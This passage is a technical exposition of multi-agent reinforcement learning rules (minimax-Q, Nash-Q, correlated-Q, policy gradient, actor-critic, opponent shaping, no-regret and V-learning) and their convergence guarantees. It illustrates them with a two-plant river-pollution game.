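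Littman compared minimax-Q with independent Q-learning in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained each learner against a copy of itself for a million steps, then froze the learned policies and trained a new opponent to beat each one. The minimax-Q policy won 37.5 per cent of its games. The Q-learning policy won none, because it was deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The Q-learning policy did better against a simple hand-written opponent, winning 76 per cent of its games to minimax-Q's 54 per cent, but Littman attributed this to luck. A Q-learner trained against random play won only 26 per cent against the same opponent.

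Minimax-Q also runs on games that aren't zero-sum, but there it finds the lowest cost an agent can guarantee itself, which may not be an equilibrium cost. In the river example, a minimax-Q agent would always dump.

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) extended the idea to agents with arbitrary costs. Its rule, Nash-Q, sets Vᵢ(s′) to agent i's cost in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so each agent must observe everyone's actions and costs and keep a table for every agent. A plant on the river would store 32 numbers. In the pricing game with 225 states and 15 prices, a firm would store 101,250, compared with 3,375 for an independent learner.

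With two agents, the Lemke–Howson algorithm can solve the stage game, but Medhin and colleagues warn that calling it every period is slow and that it may fail in degenerate games, such as some with ties. Ties are common at the start of a run. For example, if all entries start at zero, every joint action is an equilibrium.

Correlated-Q, by Greenwald and Hall, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent its own part, and no agent can gain by deviating after hearing it. This condition is stricter than the one for a coarse correlated equilibrium. The Q-values are fixed when the rule solves the stage game, so a linear program can find an equilibrium. A stage game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the modeller has to add a criterion for choosing one, such as the lowest total cost.

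All these rules need enough data to fill a table whose size grows with the product of the agents' numbers of actions. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of samples that several methods need to reach accuracy ε in zero-sum games with S states and H periods. If the players have A and B actions, a version of Nash-Q needs on the order of H⁶SAB/ε² samples, and V-learning needs on the order of H⁶S(A + B)/ε². With 15 actions each, AB is 225 and A + B is 30. The paper's own variant of Nash-Q lowers the first bound to H⁴SAB/ε², but only after about SABH¹⁰ samples, which is about 5 × 10¹⁴ for 15 actions each, 225 states and ten periods.

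### One update of each rule on the river

Suppose both plants start with the values of win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9. Plant 1's values for the four joint actions are then the same in every state:

| Plant 1's action | Neighbour treats | Neighbour dumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 20 | 24.8 |
| Dump | 20.8 | 22 |

Plant 2's table is the mirror image. An independent learner stores only the column that matches its neighbour's behaviour, which is the left column if both plants did the same thing last period and the right column otherwise.

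Both plants treated last period. Now plant 1 dumps to explore while plant 2 treats, so plant 1 pays 1 and the next state is a mismatch. The step size α is 0.15.

Under independent Q-learning, plant 1's lowest Q-value after a mismatch is 22. The target is 1 + 0.9·22 = 20.8, which equals the old entry, so nothing changes:

0.85·20.8 + 0.15·20.8 = 20.8

Under Nash-Q, plant 1 has to solve the stage game in the next state. Without randomisation, this game has two equilibria. Both plants treat and have a cost of 20, or both dump and have a cost of 22. If the solver picks the cheaper one, the target is 1 + 0.9·20 = 19, and the new entry is

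0.85·20.8 + 0.15·19 = 20.53

Nash-Q has thus moved away from an equilibrium where independent Q-learning stayed. Three more such updates reduce the entry to 19.94, less than the 20 for mutual treatment. Dumping is then plant 1's better reply to treatment, so mutual dumping is the only equilibrium of that stage game.

Always picking the more expensive equilibrium doesn't preserve the table either. The target for mutual treatment becomes 2 + 0.9·22 = 21.8, so its entry rises from 20 and eventually exceeds the 20.8 for dumping alone.

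Win-stay, lose-shift requires mutual treatment in two of the states and mutual dumping in the other two. But the joint action is itself the next state, so the correct values satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) = cᵢ(a) + 0.9 Vᵢ(a)

The right-hand side doesn't contain s, so once the estimates settle, all four states have the same stage game. A solver that uses only the Q-values will then choose the same equilibrium in every state, and the plants will ignore the past. Always dump is the only equilibrium in which they do so, so Nash-Q and correlated-Q can't settle on either of the equilibria that cost half as much. The modeller could specify which equilibrium to use in each state, but would already need to know the equilibrium the solver is supposed to find.

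### When Nash-Q converges

Hu and Wellman prove that Nash-Q converges if the stage games that arise during learning satisfy one of two conditions, restated here in costs:

- Every stage game has a global optimum, a joint policy that gives every agent its lowest possible cost at the same time.
- Every stage game has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which any agent's deviation would lower the other agents' costs.

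The agents must also use the same kind of solution throughout, either global optima or saddle points. All global optima of a game give an agent the same cost, and so do all saddle points, so the solver can return any solution of the chosen kind. The cost can differ between the two kinds, however. In the table above, mutual treatment is a global optimum with a cost of 20, and mutual dumping is a saddle point with a cost of 22. If one plant's solver returns global optima and the other's returns saddle points, the plants update towards different targets.

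If all agents have the same costs and discount factors and keep identical tables, the lowest entry is always a global optimum. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium is a saddle point, and Nash-Q amounts to minimax-Q. In other games, the conditions are hard to guarantee because they must also hold for stage games built from poor early estimates. Akchurina's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2010) calls it very restrictive to require that all equilibria met during learning be unique. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to a lemma in the convergence proof for the original 1998 version of Nash-Q, and stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

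The lemma concerned the property that makes ordinary Q-learning work: each update shrinks the largest error. Q-learning relies on the fact that the minimum of a list can't change by more than its entries do, but an equilibrium cost can. In the river's stage game, suppose the cost of dumping alone falls from 20.01 to 19.99 for both plants. Mutual treatment is then no longer an equilibrium, and if the solver had been choosing it, the equilibrium cost jumps from 20 to 22. Before discounting, the target moves 100 times as much as the table entry did.

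The experiments show that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games whose stage games violated them. It always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, the agents reached a jointly optimal path more often with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) tried Nash-Q on a single-state game with two equilibria, one of them mixed, and it failed in many runs.

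*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proves that some variants of correlated-Q converge in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have the same interests. It also reports experiments in which correlated-Q learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of other games.

### When the Q-values don't determine the policy

Even perfect Q-values may not be enough to recover an equilibrium, as Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove with a family of games that have two states and two agents. Agent 1 chooses in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2. The agent whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other agent. With γ = 3/4, one of these games has the following costs, obtained by subtracting the original rewards from 3:

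| State and action | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1, keep | 2 | 3 |
| State 1, send | 3 | 0 |
| State 2, keep | 0 | 2 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 3 |

No pair of deterministic policies that depend only on the state is an equilibrium. If agent 1 always sends, agent 2 prefers to send. Agent 1 then prefers to keep, so agent 2 prefers to keep too. But if agent 2 keeps, agent 1 prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12.

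At this equilibrium, keeping and sending both have a Q-value of 8 for the agent that chooses. The agent is therefore willing to randomise, but the tie doesn't determine the probabilities. Agent 2's probability has to be 5/12 to make agent 1 indifferent.

Suppose agent 1's cost rises from 3 to 3.5 for sending in state 1 and from 0 to 0.5 when agent 2 keeps the turn in state 2. In the new equilibrium, agent 2 sends with probability 1/4, but all eight Q-values are unchanged. A program that derives policies only from the Q-table will compute the same policies for both games, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game in the family, there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

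This rules out deriving the policy from Q-values alone, but not all learning. The paper notes that storing the state values as well might solve the problem. In the example, agent 1's value in state 2 is 6.67 in the first game and 6 in the second. Since its Q-values there are 5 if agent 2 keeps and 9 if agent 2 sends, the state value determines agent 2's probability of sending. Prasad and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for values and policies together.

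Zinkevich and colleagues suggest accepting a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies and no agent can gain by deviating at any point. They tested value iteration, the version of these methods that takes the payoffs and transitions as given, on random games with γ = 0.75. In 26 per cent of the games with simultaneous moves, three actions per agent and the largest number of states, no variant converged to a stationary equilibrium. The variant that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff found a cyclic equilibrium about 99 per cent of the time. To play a cyclic equilibrium, the agents would need a shared clock, and a mediator if their actions have to be correlated.

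### Forecasting instead of solving

An agent can also use a joint-action table without solving stage games. It counts how often the others have taken each action in each state, treats these frequencies as their policy, and chooses its best response. It has to observe the others' actions but not their costs. Albrecht and colleagues call this joint-action learning with agent modelling. The method builds on fictitious play, an older rule for single-period games.

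This approach can keep win-stay, lose-shift in the river game because the forecasts differ between states even though the Q-values don't. After mutual treatment, plant 1 treats as long as plant 2 has dumped less than 22 per cent of the time in that state. After a mismatch, plant 2 has nearly always dumped, so plant 1 dumps too.

In fictitious play, each agent plays a best response to the observed frequencies of the other agents' past actions. These frequencies change slowly when another agent changes its policy, and the best response is a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, two agents using fictitious play choose each action a third of the time in the long run, which matches the equilibrium. However, their choices in any given round are deterministic and can be predicted from the history.

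### Policy gradient and actor-critic methods

A policy-gradient method stores action probabilities, or parameters θᵢ that determine them, and changes them in the direction that lowers the agent's cost:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − κ ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ

where κ is the step size. With the others' policies fixed, the gradient is

∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Qᵢ(sₜ, aᵢₜ) ∂ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ)/∂θᵢ ]

Each term makes an action less likely in proportion to its Q-value, so probability shifts from actions with higher Q-values to those with lower ones. An agent can estimate the gradient from its own play by replacing Qᵢ with the discounted cost that followed each action, without observing the other agents' actions or costs. Each update takes only a few multiplications.

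If the river game is played once and plants 1 and 2 treat with probabilities p and q, plant 1's expected cost is 4 + p − 3q. The derivative with respect to p is 1 for every q, so plant 1 reduces p by κ at every update until it always dumps.

Gradient methods suit games with mixed equilibria better than greedy rules do. Suppose a plant has two outlets and an inspector can watch only one per period. The plant loses 1 if it uses the watched outlet, and the inspector loses 1 if the plant uses the other one. In equilibrium, both choose the first outlet with probability 1/2. If the inspector watches the first outlet with probability 0.51, a greedy plant with accurate estimates moves entirely to the second. The inspector then switches to the second outlet, and the plant moves back to the first.

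If the plant uses the first outlet with probability p and the inspector watches it with probability q, the derivative of the plant's cost with respect to p is 2q − 1, which is 0.02 here. With κ = 0.1, the plant lowers p by only 0.002. A gradient learner can therefore represent the equilibrium and stay close to it for a while, but it won't necessarily reach it, because two such learners can circle around the equilibrium.

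Actor-critic methods reduce the noise in the estimated gradient. The critic estimates the value V(s) of each state under the current policies, and the actor adjusts the probabilities. After each period, the agent computes the surprise δ, the difference between what it now expects to pay and what it expected before:

δ = c + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

θ ← θ − κδ ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ

For example, suppose plant 1 treats with probability 0.9 after mutual treatment, and let θ be the corresponding log odds. The critic's values are 20 after mutual treatment and 22 after a mismatch. If plant 1 treats and its neighbour dumps to explore, then δ = 5 + 0.9·22 − 20 = 4.8. With κ = 0.1, the log odds fall by 0.1·4.8·(1 − 0.9) = 0.048, and the probability of treating falls from 0.9 to 0.896. By contrast, two such events in a row could reverse a greedy Q-learner's choice.

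The factor 1 − 0.9 in this calculation also makes nearly deterministic policies slow to change. At a probability of 0.999, the same surprise would lower the probability of treating by less than one millionth, so a plant whose policy becomes nearly deterministic too early may take very long to change it. The gradient weights each state by how often play reaches it. If the plants nearly always treat, they learn little about what to do after a mismatch, so they may end up with threats they would not want to carry out, as with tit-for-tat. Starting new runs from random states reduces this problem.

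Guarantees for these methods depend on the kind of game. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) cites an actor-critic rule by Chen and co-authors that uses only the agent's own payoffs and has finite-time guarantees in zero-sum games. Prasad and colleagues' method is meant for games with arbitrary payoffs, but its agents must also observe each other's actions and payoffs. It doesn't solve stage games, and its computation per step grows linearly with the number of agents. It converged in every run on the single-state game where Nash-Q often failed, and needed about 21 iterations per state on a game with 810,000 states.

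### Opponent shaping

The methods above take the other agents' current policies as given, or forecast them from past play. Opponent shaping also takes into account how the others will learn from what the agent does. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take the gradient step

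Δθ₂ = −η ∂J₂/∂θ₂

and minimises J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of J₁(θ₁, θ₂). Agent 2's step depends on θ₁, so differentiating through it adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ − κ [ ∂J₁/∂θ₁ − η (∂J₁/∂θ₂)(∂²J₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ]

The second derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∂J₁/∂θ₂ measures how agent 1's cost changes with agent 2's policy. To compute the term, agent 1 needs agent 2's policy and cost function, or estimates of them.

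For a small example, suppose plant 1 treats with probability x if its neighbour treated last period and otherwise dumps. Plant 2 treats with probability y whatever happened. Starting as if both had just treated, their discounted costs at γ = 0.9 are

J₁ = 40 + x + 9xy − 30y

J₂ = 40 + 10y − 3x − 27xy

At x = y = 0.5, plant 1's ordinary gradient is 1 + 9y = 5.5, so an ordinary learner would lower x and reciprocate less. The derivative of J₁ with respect to y is −25.5 and the second derivative of J₂ is −27. With η = 0.02, the extra term is −0.02·25.5·27 = −13.8. The sum is negative, so plant 1 raises x. Reciprocating costs it more now, but teaches plant 2 to treat. (The exact derivative has another term, which is only 0.6 here and doesn't change the sign.)

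Shaping needn't produce an equilibrium of the original game. In the example, plant 2 benefits from treating as long as x is above 10/27, or about 0.37. A shaping plant 1 would therefore keep x near 0.37 while plant 2 treats almost always. This costs plant 1 about 13.7 and plant 2 about 38.9. If plant 2's policy were fixed at always treating, plant 1 could lower its cost to 10 by never treating, so this isn't an equilibrium of the game restricted to these policies. Plant 1 forgoes that reduction only because its learning rule accounts for plant 2's continued learning.

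When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary gradient learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that these agents often learn tit-for-tat, which is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that LOLA can converge to points where the agents' ordinary gradients aren't zero, and proposed reducing the shaping term when it would cause this. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) looks for updates that are consistent with each other when both agents shape each other's learning.

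Later methods avoid the second derivatives. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the opponent's whole learning process as an environment and trains an agent across many such processes. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) raises the probability of actions that benefit the other agent when earlier interactions have gone well for the agent itself. Both suit a modeller who wants to know what a strategic learner could achieve against other learners. A modeller who wants an equilibrium should use shaping only to generate candidates, and then check whether any agent could gain by deviating from each candidate while the others' policies stay fixed.

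### Matching the rule to the game

*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) observes that learning rules that require coordination and heavy computation are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as models of how self-interested agents learn. This distinction matters if the modeller wants to know what separate learners would do, but not if the modeller only wants an equilibrium and can record everything in a simulator.

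For the river game with one period of memory, independent Q-learning is a sensible first choice. It can settle on any of the three deterministic equilibria, so the modeller should run it from many starting Q-tables. Nash-Q would take more computation per step and could settle only on the always-dump equilibrium.

| Feature of the game | Rule to try first | What each agent observes besides the state | Main risk |
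| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents with opposite interests | Minimax-Q | Both actions, own cost | A linear program in every period |
| Identical costs for all agents | Q-learning over joint actions | All actions, the common cost | Agents may pick different optima if there are ties |
| Cooperation depends on remembering past actions | Independent Q-learning | Own cost | Exploration by others can upset the estimates |
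| Different costs, and one equilibrium in each stage game | Nash-Q or correlated-Q | All actions and costs | A second equilibrium may appear during learning |
| Equilibrium requires randomising | Independent actor-critic | Own cost | Policies may circle around the equilibrium |
| Agents try to influence each other's learning | Opponent shaping | Others' policies and costs, or long records of their learning | The result may not be an equilibrium |

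## Knowing when the learning will converge, and to what

A claim that a learning run has converged may mean that the agents' policies have settled, that the average of their play has settled, or that they have reached an equilibrium. A run can meet one of these conditions without the others, and theorems about learning in games differ in which they guarantee.

Policies can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose the plants learn the single-period river game by gradient steps, and each step lowers a plant's probability of treating by the step size κ. If κ starts at 0.1 and halves at every update, the steps add up to 0.2. Plants that began by always treating then settle at treating 80 per cent of the time, although each could still save by dumping.

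The average of the policies can converge while the policies themselves keep changing. In the example of the plant with two outlets and the inspector who can watch only one, both choose the first outlet with probability 1/2 at equilibrium. Near that equilibrium, gradient steps make the two probabilities circle around it. With κ = 0.1, every update also increases their distance from it by about 2 per cent, so a pair that starts 0.01 away reaches the edge of the possible policies after about 200 updates. If the steps shrink as 1/√n, the policies still don't converge, but their averages approach the equilibrium value of 1/2.

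Outside zero-sum games, the average policy may not be an equilibrium even if it converges. Suppose both plants on the river play grim trigger for half their updates and always dump for the other half. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria. Under the average policy, each plant treats half the time after mutual treatment and dumps after any other outcome. Starting from mutual treatment, this policy costs each plant 38.7, but a plant that switched to always dumping would pay 38.5.

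Many theorems guarantee only that at least one policy reached during learning, the "best iterate", is close to an equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, point out that this guarantee is more useful to a modeller who simulates a game to compute an equilibrium than to agents who learn as they play. The modeller can test the saved policies and keep the best, while the agents get the payoffs from whatever policies they are currently playing.

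### Two agents with opposite interests

Zero-sum games have the strongest guarantees, for a reason that goes back to Shapley. Start with a guess v(s) at the value of each state. In every state, solve the one-period game with costs

c(s, a, o) + γ E v(s′)

where a and o are the two agents' actions, and replace v(s) with the value of that game. If no entry in the cost table changes by more than ε, the value can't change by more than ε either. The agent that minimises could keep its old strategy and pay at most ε more, and its opponent could keep its own and collect at most ε less. The guess enters the table only after multiplication by γ, so each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its size, as in a one-agent problem.

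This argument fails for general costs because a tiny change in the table can make the equilibrium cost jump, as in the Nash-Q example. Such a jump can't occur in a zero-sum game because all equilibria have the same value.

Independent policy gradient also approaches an equilibrium in these games when two agents see only the state and their own actions and rewards, provided that one of them uses much smaller steps than the other (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020). The fast learner stays close to a best response, so the slow one in effect minimises its worst-case loss. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) notes that this result and its successors depend on the game having the same value whether the minimum or the maximum is taken first.

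### Markov potential games

Leonardos and colleagues studied Markov potential games, in which one agent's change of policy changes its own cost and a common function Φ, the potential, by the same amount:

Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

from every starting state. The agents' costs may be very different, but the part of agent i's cost that is not in Φ depends only on the others' policies, so agent i can't affect it.

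The derivative of each agent's cost with respect to its own policy is therefore the derivative of Φ with respect to that policy. When all agents take a gradient step on their own costs, together they take one gradient step on Φ. With a small enough step size, Φ falls at every update, and since it can't fall forever, the updates must become small. The proof then uses a property of one-agent problems called gradient dominance to show that a point where Φ has stopped falling is an equilibrium. Gradient dominance means that if no small change to a policy lowers the discounted cost, no large change does either, so every agent is playing a best response at such a point.

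With exact gradients, the bound on the number of updates needed to come within ε of an equilibrium grows as 1/ε². With gradients estimated from play, it grows as 1/ε⁶, so ten times the accuracy can take up to a million times as many updates. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) lowers the bound to order 1/ε⁵ samples for agents that learn from their own play, and to 1/ε⁴ if a simulator is available. Its results also cover objectives that aren't sums over periods, such as those with a penalty for visiting some states too rarely.

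These bounds are too large to use for setting a training budget. For a potential game the size of the river example, with two agents, two actions, four equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, the exact-gradient bound at ε = 0.1 is about 37 billion updates, even if Φ never exceeds 1. The bound also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, because otherwise an agent may never learn what to do in states that the current policies avoid. It guarantees only that the best iterate is good, and the last iterate may be worse.

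A modeller can't recognise a Markov potential game by looking at one state at a time. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, restated here in costs. Agent A incurs a cost of 2 in one state, agent B incurs a cost of 2 in the other, and neither cost depends on the agents' actions. But the next state depends on whether their actions match, so each agent tries to steer play to the state where the other incurs the cost. Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium and this game has none, so it isn't a Markov potential game. The paper also gives a Markov potential game that contains a state in which the agents' immediate interests are completely opposed.

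Two conditions are easier to check. A game qualifies if all agents have identical costs, or if every state's one-period game has a potential and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions. The river game meets the second condition if the plants have no memory. Its potential is then ten times the sum of the plants' probabilities of treating, and gradient learning leads both to dump. One period of memory makes cooperation possible, but the game then has no potential, as the loop of strategy changes showed, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

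### Starting near an equilibrium

Giannou and colleagues place conditions on the equilibrium rather than on the game. They call an equilibrium stable if the agents' combined gradient step points at least partly towards it from every nearby policy. Agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with a probability as near to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small and shrink suitably. The policies the agents actually play converge, so there is no need to average them or search for the best iterate.

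The agents play a game that stops at random, which is equivalent to discounting. They keep their policies fixed until the game stops, then update them and start again. If they estimate gradients only from their own rewards, the squared distance from their policies to a well-behaved equilibrium shrinks as 1/√n, under a condition on how sharply the gradients point back towards it. With unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, the squared distance shrinks as 1/n.

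The result is stronger for strict equilibria, in which every agent would lose by changing its action in any state. The agents can reach such an equilibrium exactly, after finitely many updates, if each agent keeps a running total of its gradient steps and converts the total to valid probabilities only when it has to act. Near a strict equilibrium the total keeps growing in the same direction, and eventually no single noisy estimate can pull the policy away. The time this takes depends on the smallest margin between the equilibrium action and any other. If the steps shrink as n^−0.7, halving the margin makes the bound on this time ten times larger.

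All three deterministic equilibria on the river are strict, because in every state one action has a lower Q-value. So if play can start in any of the four states, policy gradient converges to each of these equilibria when it starts close enough to it.

How near is near enough can be worked out for a small family of policies. Suppose the plants treat with probabilities x and y after mutual treatment, and otherwise dump. At x = y = 1 both use grim trigger, and at 0 both always dump. Starting from mutual treatment, plant 1's discounted cost and its derivative are

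J₁ = (40 + x − 3y − 36xy)/(1 − 0.9xy)

∂J₁/∂x = (1 − 2.7y²)/(1 − 0.9xy)²

The derivative is negative if y exceeds about 0.61. Two plants that both start at 0.7 therefore move towards grim trigger and a cost of 20, while two that both start at 0.5 move towards dumping and a cost of 40. At the threshold, both plants are indifferent between the two strategies, which gives a randomised equilibrium with a cost of 38.2. If both plants move slightly above or below it together, gradient learning takes them further away.

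Giannou and colleagues explain why such guarantees can only be local. A game may have several equilibria, or cycles that attract the learners instead. However close the agents start to an equilibrium, unlucky noisy estimates may push them out of the region from which they would have converged. For example, a few bad samples can lead two plants at 0.65 to dump forever.

### Why no rule works in every game

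*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that the difficulty isn't specific to gradient learning. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Nearly every independent learning rule fits this definition. The paper proves that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

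At an equilibrium where agent i randomises between two actions, it is indifferent between them, so any other mixture of the two would also be a best response as long as the others keep their strategies fixed. For some payoffs of the other agents, that mixture would be part of the only equilibrium, and a learning rule that converges to equilibrium in every game would have to let agent i keep playing it. Because agent i's rule doesn't use the others' payoffs, agent i must keep playing that mixture in the original game too. It therefore reacts to the others' deviations from equilibrium but never corrects its own.

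The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, where the entries measure each agent's correction of its own deviation. Deviations in every direction die out at an exponential rate only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. That is impossible here, because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which is zero. For the plant and the inspector, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 2i and −2i, so play near it moves in circles. The randomised equilibrium on the river has one negative and one positive eigenvalue, which makes it a saddle, a point that play approaches from some directions and leaves in others.

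Agents can't always avoid this problem even if they know each other's payoffs. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers every rule that maps the agents' current mixed strategies continuously to the next ones, whatever information was used to design it. The paper proves that for some games, no such rule converges to Nash equilibria from all starting points. These games are degenerate, meaning that a tiny change in payoffs would alter their structure. But for approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance, the paper proves a similar result for a set of games that has positive volume, so tiny changes in payoffs don't remove the problem.

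Both theorems concern single-period games, but they also apply to any method meant for all stochastic games, because a stochastic game can have just one state. They do not exclude rules that use randomness, memory or sudden jumps, such as the satisficing rules mentioned earlier, which search at random until every agent is content. Such a search can take an extremely long time in a large game. Neither theorem implies that a particular rule will fail in a particular game.

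### Gradient play in linear-quadratic games

Linear-quadratic games are good for measuring how often gradient learning fails, because the coupled Riccati equations give an equilibrium to compare it with. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, if the starting states vary in every direction, the agents' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Gradient learning can then converge only to a Nash equilibrium, though it may not converge at all.

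They then generated random games with two agents and a two-dimensional state. Each agent has one control and so learns two numbers. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices A, with every entry uniform between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game and checked whether it was a saddle of the gradient dynamics. Agents that start at random near a saddle have zero probability of converging to it, however small their steps.

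Depending on the parameters, this happened in 0 to 25 per cent of the games. The share was highest when each agent's objective depended mainly on a different component of the state. In one sweep over the second agent's influence on the state, the search found no saddles. The percentages therefore apply only to these families of random games and are not a failure rate for linear-quadratic games in general.

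Mazumdar and colleagues also ran gradient learning in two of the games with saddles. The agents started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used steps of 0.05. In each game they moved away from it and ended up in a cycle, and different starting points led to the same cycle. Neither the average policies nor the average costs matched the equilibrium. The same problem affects agents that estimate their gradients from samples, and actor-critic methods, because on average they follow the same path.

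The same test works for the two plants that adjust a pollution level. With a = 1, both eigenvalues at the equilibrium are positive (about 7.5 and 1.7), so it attracts learners that take cost-minimising steps. With a = 3, the game has three equilibria. The symmetric one, where both plants use k ≈ 1.28, has eigenvalues of about 19.5 and −0.6, so it is a saddle. Two identical plants that start with exactly the same k can still reach it, but any difference between their k values doubles about every 24 updates with a step size of 0.05. The other two equilibria attract learners, so gradient learning tends to lead to one plant doing most of the adjusting, at several times the other's cost. A modeller who assumed symmetry would have computed equal costs for both.

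Additional structure can restore convergence. In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, for example, an equilibrium can't be a saddle of this kind. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) shows that two agents converge to the equilibrium from any suitable stabilising start if one leads, the other follows, and the leader uses natural gradient steps, which adjust for how strongly each parameter affects behaviour.

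*Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) allows several agents with arbitrary quadratic costs. It proves that natural policy gradient converges to the equilibrium over a finite horizon if the random shocks to the state are large enough relative to the model's other parameters. In the paper's experiments, adding noise made learning converge in games where it might otherwise not have. The result is compatible with the one by Mazumdar and colleagues because their games have an infinite horizon and no shocks after the starting state.

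### No regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

In general games, learning theory can promise more about the record of play than about the policies. The promise concerns regret, which is how much less an agent would have paid on average with the best single action in hindsight:

Regret = (1/n) [ Σₜ cᵢ(aₜ) − min over b of Σₜ cᵢ(b, a₋ᵢₜ) ]

A no-regret rule makes the agent's average regret approach zero as the number of rounds n grows, whatever the other agents do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that such a rule has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict the agent's next action could always give that action a low payoff and the others a high one.

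The standard rule, called exponential weights, picks each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(−C/h), where C is the total cost the action would have had so far and h is the range of the costs. With k actions and a suitable ε, the expected regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For the river played as a series of separate single-period games, h = 4 and k = 2, so about 4,400 rounds guarantee an expected regret of at most 0.1.

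If every agent has regret of at most δ, then for every agent i and action b

average of cᵢ(aₜ) ≤ average of cᵢ(b, a₋ᵢₜ) + δ

This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with tolerance δ, where the mediator picks each joint action with probability equal to its frequency during the run. The agents don't need an actual mediator, because their shared learning history correlates their actions. The theorem doesn't require their policies to converge. Hartline also describes a stricter form of regret, which measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. If this regret vanishes as well, the frequencies of joint actions approach a correlated equilibrium.

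The argument is harder to extend to games with states, because the record of play can't show what a plant with memory would have paid had it used tit-for-tat from the start. Its neighbour would have seen different actions, learned something else and behaved differently.

### V-learning and its time-dependent policies

V-learning avoids this problem in games with a known last period. Each agent runs a separate no-regret rule for every state and period, and adds an estimated value of the next state to its immediate cost. Each agent needs a table only for its own actions, so the number of samples required grows with the largest number of actions any one agent has, not with the number of joint actions. According to Giannou and colleagues' summary of its guarantees, the record of play approaches the set of CCEs at a rate of 1/√n, and in two-agent zero-sum games the average policy approaches an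 equilibrium at the same rate.

The CCE isn't a policy that an agent could write down as one table of probabilities. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, use an output procedure of the same general kind:

1. In the first period, the agents jointly draw one of the past training rounds, with more weight on recent ones, and play the policies of that round.
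2. In the next period, they draw again, but only from training rounds up to the one they just used.
3. They continue in this way until the last period.

Play therefore depends on the date and on a sequence of shared draws. With 46 periods, about half the weight in the first draw falls on the last 1.5 per cent of the training rounds. The restriction in the second step matters because the costs an agent expected in a given training round depended on what all the agents had learned by then.

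Yorulmaz and Basar prove that the most an agent could gain by deviating shrinks as log T / T after T rounds. The best earlier rate was (log T)⁵ / T, which is about 36,000 times larger at a million rounds, ignoring constants. Both rates are faster than 1/√T because all agents use the same slowly changing rule, so the latest costs are usually a good forecast of the next ones. Agents following the rule don't exploit each other's reliance on this forecast, though an adversary could.

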